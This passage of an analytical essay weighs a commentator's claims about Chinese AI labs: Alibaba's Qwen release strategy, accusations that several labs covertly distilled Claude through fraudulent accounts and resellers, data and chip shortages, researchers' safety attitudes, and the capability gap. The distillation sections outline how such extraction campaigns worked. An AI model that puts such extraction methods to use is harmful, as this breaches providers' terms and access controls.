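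Xu also argued that open source grows through decentralisation and a long period without commercial targets, so a central team with a revenue goal would kill it. This describes a community software project, such as the database he once promoted at PingCAP, better than a language model. Alibaba always built Qwen itself. Outsiders could adapt the weights after release, but they did not train them, and putting the Qwen team under Wu did not take away any role they had. As for revenue, Alibaba makes money when customers run models on its cloud, whoever built them. Its executives told analysts in August that its margins on hosting other companies' models and its own were very similar, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. By then Alibaba was selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own chips.

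Xu was still right about the pressure on the researchers. A team that has to support a $100 billion target will find it harder to justify spending months on small models for hobbyists. Recode China AI also expected Alibaba to invest less in open source, though it did not expect the company to close its models immediately.

Finally, Xu rejected rumours that the government had ordered Alibaba to stop giving its models away. He pointed out that the day after Lin resigned, Premier Li Qiang had promised to support open-source AI communities in his annual report to the legislature. He wrote that Alibaba's decision was "completely idiosyncratic to its business strategy." A speech in favour of open source cannot rule out a private request to one company, but Xu's explanation was better supported than the rumour, because the people spreading it had offered even less evidence. Neither he nor they had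 established that Alibaba had decided to close Qwen at all.

### What Alibaba released next

Alibaba published the weights of two more Qwen models within five weeks of Xu's post. Willison (2026) tried many of the new models as they came out and wrote about them in *64 posts tagged "qwen"*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters (used at a time) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | By 22 April | 35 billion (3 billion) | Public |
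| Qwen3.6-27B | By 22 April | 27 billion (all) | Public |
| Qwen3.7 Max | May | — | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Public from 12 August |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | 27 billion (all) | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | By 26 August | 125 billion (6 billion) | Public |
| Qwen4-Max | September | 2.4 trillion | No release mentioned on the November earnings call |

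Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 Max closed in May, as it had every earlier Max model. This made it look as if Xu might still be right, but Google similarly keeps Gemini closed while releasing the weights of its Gemma models. Alibaba departed from its usual practice that summer by becoming more open. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, reported that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July and promised to release its weights, but at first gave no benchmarks to support its boast that only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better. Alibaba released the weights nine days after the formal launch.

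According to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), Alibaba said that any developer, research institution or company could freely download, deploy and use the Qwen3.8 series. Alibaba also sells access to a version of Qwen3.8-Max on its own cloud, which adds features for production use that the public weights lack. *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026) gives the price of this version in China as 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens.

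The small models' quality did not collapse after Lin left either. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good laptop, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index. Willison noted that this was one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both more than 25 times its size. Some of the work on the model may date from Lin's time, so the score is weaker evidence of how the team will do in 2027.

It is unclear why Alibaba changed its mind about Max. It may have been responding to Moonshot, which had launched Kimi K3 with a promise of open weights only days before the preview of Qwen3.8. A closed model is hard to sell against a free one of similar quality. Recode China AI had predicted this kind of pressure in March, though it expected DeepSeek to be the source. Willison passes on a different theory from the analyst Ben Thompson, that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source influenced the decision. Both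 explanations fit the timing. If Thompson is right, Beijing did push Alibaba towards openness, and Xu was too quick to treat the matter as purely business strategy.

Alibaba's own explanation was commercial. On the August call, Wu said that a thriving ecosystem of open models increases demand for Alibaba's cloud services, "creating a virtuous cycle". In its written summary of the results, Alibaba (2026) referred to "Qwen's open-source strategy" and reported more than three billion total downloads. Alibaba did not say how much of its cloud revenue comes from people who first downloaded a free model, and Xu's 2025 post gives a good reason to think that foreign users contribute little. Even so, the executives with the $100 billion target were now citing demand for cloud services as a reason to release weights, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's claim that such targets are fatal to open source.

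Wu again said nothing about open weights in his prepared remarks on the November call, as transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), though he praised Qwen4-Max and repeated the revenue target, now for the calendar year 2030. His silence two months after Qwen4-Max's launch suggests that Alibaba was keeping the model closed. The financial pressure continued. The division that contains the model labs and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the September quarter, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

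Xu was right that Alibaba had put revenue first and that the team he admired was breaking up. His claim about "Qwen, as we know it" is correct if he meant Lin's team. His forecast about the models was wrong. Alibaba kept releasing open Qwen models throughout the spring and summer, and in August it released a larger open model than any it had released under Lin. His more cautious view of 4 March, that Alibaba was following Google, better predicted what it did in the spring. If Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it will return to selling its best model and giving away the rest, as it did when Xu was still praising it.

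## How he compares the labs with each other and with US labs

Xu traced the "death" of Qwen to the demands of a large parent company. Three months later, in June 2026, he argued that a large parent also gives a lab data that startups lack. In much of his comparison of the labs, he looks at what data, chips and people each one has, and what it does when one of these runs short.

### Who distils, and why

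In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

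After visiting all three labs, Xu (2026) argued in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that they distill because they are independent, not because they are Chinese. An in-house lab can train on data from its parent's products, as Google's Gemini can with YouTube. A startup has no such source, so it takes a shortcut and collects a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning. Xu concluded that shutting off distillation would set the independent labs back for a while and affect Alibaba, Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance much less.

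He conceded that in-house labs might be distilling too, but he assumed that Anthropic would have named them if it had caught them. Anthropic had already accused one of them, Alibaba, in a letter dated 10 June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* described the letter eight days after Xu's post. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, the largest campaign Anthropic knew of. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies.

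| Lab | Xu's category | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Independent | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | Independent | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Independent | Over 13 million | Named, no count |
| Z.ai | Independent | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
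| Alibaba (Qwen) | In-house | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | In-house | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| ByteDance (Seed) | In-house | Not named | Not named |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | In-house | Not named | Not named |

The seventh company was SenseTime, which had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Z.ai's absence in February fit poorly with Xu's theory, since Z.ai is as independent as the other three, but its appearance in September supports the theory. Alibaba and Xiaomi are a bigger problem for it. Alibaba has one of the richest stores of product data in China, yet it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, nearly twice DeepSeek's rate.

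The Xiaomi case suggests that Xu is wrong to treat product data as a substitute for distillation. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and coding sessions with its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. This combined realistic tasks from users with good answers from Claude, so the product data made distillation more effective. Videos and shopping records don't contain the worked reasoning that a coding agent learns from, so a lab with a rich parent company may want that reasoning just as much as a startup does.

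ByteDance is still the best example in Xu's favour. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller labs that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models. A company with other income can more easily follow such a rule, which fits Xu's division, but ByteDance's slower progress suggests that its own data did not make up for not distilling.

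Almost all these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that such American accusations lacked evidence. It also said they applied a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no examples, while Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

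The American government has gone further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, the five in the table with the largest counts plus StepFun. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said Beijing was probably aware of it. This is close to the view Xu wrote his post to oppose, that China as a whole progresses by copying. The agencies base their conclusion on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows that the labs value distillation but not how much of their progress comes from it. The agencies are also careless about dates when they say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions. Beijing called the advisory groundless and distillation "a common practice",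 according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

### What happened to China's data advantage

In a June 2026 post, Xu set out to "bust" the myth that China has a data advantage in building frontier models. He did not mention that he had argued for a version of it a year earlier.

In June 2025 he had written on Interconnected that China had two advantages in data. Its factories and other industries produced large amounts of good data about real problems, and experts in those fields could help design the rewards used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Chinese labs also had the Chinese internet almost to themselves, because American labs had stayed out of China, and could still collect text from the rest of the world. Even then he rejected the cruder argument that a large population with little privacy must produce plenty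 of data, and he noted that censors keep deleting parts of the Chinese internet.

By 2026 he still believed in the first advantage, for manufacturing and supply chains, but no longer in the second. He cites the tour as the reason. American labs buy data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay programmers and consultants to write and assess examples of skilled work. Xu and his companions found no comparable industry in China. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor.

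This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese labs have better data overall, but it doesn't answer his earlier point about web text, because the two posts are mostly about different materials. A model learns language and general knowledge from web text and learns to do a job from the paid examples, and labs now compete more over the paid examples. His 2025 argument about experts is weakened most, because China may have the experts but lack companies that turn their knowledge into training data.

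Xu expects the shortage to pass, because selling data needs little capital and somebody will meet the demand. There was no sign of this by July 2026. Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot had risen steeply since February, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Can the student beat the teacher?

Xu also argued that a distilled model can never be more capable than the model it learned from. He had suggested to Nathan Lambert that if the US wants to keep China behind, it might do well to let some distillation continue.

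The simplest kind of distillation does behave this way. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives results for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The largest of these Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. They all did worse than R1 on the two other tests as well. But they were all smaller than R1, so the results cannot show what happens when the model being trained is as large as the one it learns from, or larger.

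A lab can also get around the limit in several ways. It can learn from more than one teacher, and the American agencies list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among Moonshot's sources. It can train only on the teacher's correct answers. It can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. A model trained this way produces its own attempts and learns from those that score well, so it may find a solution that the teacher could not have written but can recognise as good.

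Xu's "never" therefore applies only to imitation, and frontier labs do more than imitate. He partly admits this at the end of the post, where he says hardworking people can take a student past its teacher. His suggestion to Lambert looks risky for the same reason. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a lab come close to frontier ability with several times less compute. The lab can then use the compute it saves for its own research.

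### Chips

Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully make up for the shortage of compute, which it estimates is about tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Xu reported on Interconnected that some labs on his tour told him they use three-fifths of their chips for research and one-fifth each for pre-training and post-training. Others put about half into research. Xu attributes this emphasis on research to scarcity. A lab with enough chips for only a few large training runs needs to be confident that each will work, so it tests many ideas on a small scale first. One team's "jaws literally dropped" when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

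The ratio is less peculiar to China than Xu implies. Epoch AI finds that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI labs in general. The ratio also leaves out the chips that serve customers, which Moonshot ran short of when Kimi K3 came out. The heavy spending on research supports another of Xu's points, that the published cost of a final training run is a poor guide to the cost of a model. He criticized both DeepSeek and OpenAI on this point on Interconnected in August 2025, after OpenAI had given such a figure for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years.

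Xu has been less consistent than he suggests about whether US export controls hold back Chinese labs. In May 2026 he called the chip shortage the labs' most immediate obstacle and wrote that he had foreseen it 18 months earlier. Yet in June 2025 he had written that advanced chips were becoming less scarce and that talent was becoming the bigger bottleneck.

The evidence better supports his 2026 view. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would reach about 141,000 in early 2028. In April 2026, Epoch AI had written that American frontier labs would soon have data centres with millions of chips each.

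Chinese chips will not close the gap soon. The main constraint on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

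Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that the labs still depend on Nvidia. They think the labs commonly use Chinese chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Alibaba and ByteDance have operated their own data centres for years and rent capacity to startups, while Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek are only now hiring people to build or run theirs. Xu's division between in-house and independent labs may therefore explain more about the labs' access to chips than about their data. Being in-house does not guarantee enough compute, however, since a shortage of it was one of the likely reasons the Qwen team broke up.

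### Young researchers and the question of safety

The student interns Xu met were mostly in their mid-twenties and had not studied abroad. The labs relied on them partly because the labs put little value on seniority. People at the labs told him that the field is so new that a professor or an experienced engineer has no great advantage over a bright student. Several labs had stopped looking for ideas at academic conferences because papers appear there too late to be useful.

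Job advertisements support him. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience and American ones for 5.5. Counting only advertisements that state a requirement raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

ByteDance recruits the same way, through its Top Seed programme for students and recent graduates. Xu doesn't say why rivals feared its Seed team most. The team's models can't be the whole reason if smaller labs have overtaken them. The researchers were probably thinking of what Seed could do with ByteDance's chips, money and users.

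Xu found few "philosopher kings" among these young researchers, by which he meant people who debate what AI will do to society. They agreed that AI should not do bad things but thought their government was responsible for making sure of that. He attributes this to the political system. He argues that an American researcher who worries about AI can campaign or lobby, while a Chinese one has no such outlet and so has little reason to spend time on the question.

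There is good evidence for the American half of this contrast. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The Chinese half is harder to judge. If researchers have no safe way to act on their worries, as Xu suggests, they also have reason not to share them with a group of foreign writers. His explanation therefore weakens his observation, because the people he met may have been either unconcerned or careful about what they said.

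Ya-Qin Zhang, who leads the Tsinghua institute Xu visited, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, a safety decision it made itself. These examples don't contradict what Xu heard from junior staff, but they do mean that the staff's attitude is a poor guide to what their employers will do. Z.ai's commitments also did not prevent it from releasing the model whose hacking ability alarmed the House committees.

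### How far behind

Xu reported in two 2025 posts that Chinese open-weight models ranked above American ones. In August he noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss, though the most capable American open-weight model, scored below DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B on Artificial Analysis's index. In November he wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had taken first place among open-weight models. These rankings are weak evidence of how far apart the two countries' best models were, because OpenAI was keeping its best models closed and the larger version of gpt-oss had 120 billion parameters against Kimi's one trillion.

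Xu was more interested in DeepSeek's influence on gpt-oss. He argued that OpenAI would not have released it as it did without DeepSeek's example, and pointed to the permissive licence, the accompanying tools and users' access to the model's full reasoning. These similarities do not prove that DeepSeek was the cause, and Alibaba was already using the same licence for Qwen. Not all US labs have stayed this open about reasoning. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's, to make copying harder.

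Estimates in months are a more useful measure of the gap between Chinese and American models. Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in June that Chinese labs were at most a year behind and perhaps much closer. In April, Epoch AI found that the gap was roughly steady on an index that combines many benchmarks, though it quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap might actually be widening.

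The results from summer 2026 are mixed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Alibaba's own benchmarks put Qwen3.8 second only to Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6, and that Moonshot had made similar claims for Kimi K3. But K3 was far behind the frontier at hacking in a British test, while Z.ai's newest model was about five months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the same skill. Labs choose which benchmarks to publish, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models in particular may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. The American companies have released stronger models since August, so the summer rankings may not hold in December.

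If compute matters as much as Xu said, the controls should have caused Chinese models to fall steadily further behind, but up to April 2026 they had not clearly done so. Epoch AI attributes this to the compute gap also staying about the same. It adds that American data centres now under construction could widen that gap in the near term.

Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that Chinese labs have kept up in significant part by taking capabilities from American models. Xu thinks they would soon recover if they could no longer do this. Anthropic has made Claude's reasoning harder to extract with each recent release, which may test these claims. If Anthropic is right, Chinese models should start to fall behind as these defences improve, and not only those from the independent labs.
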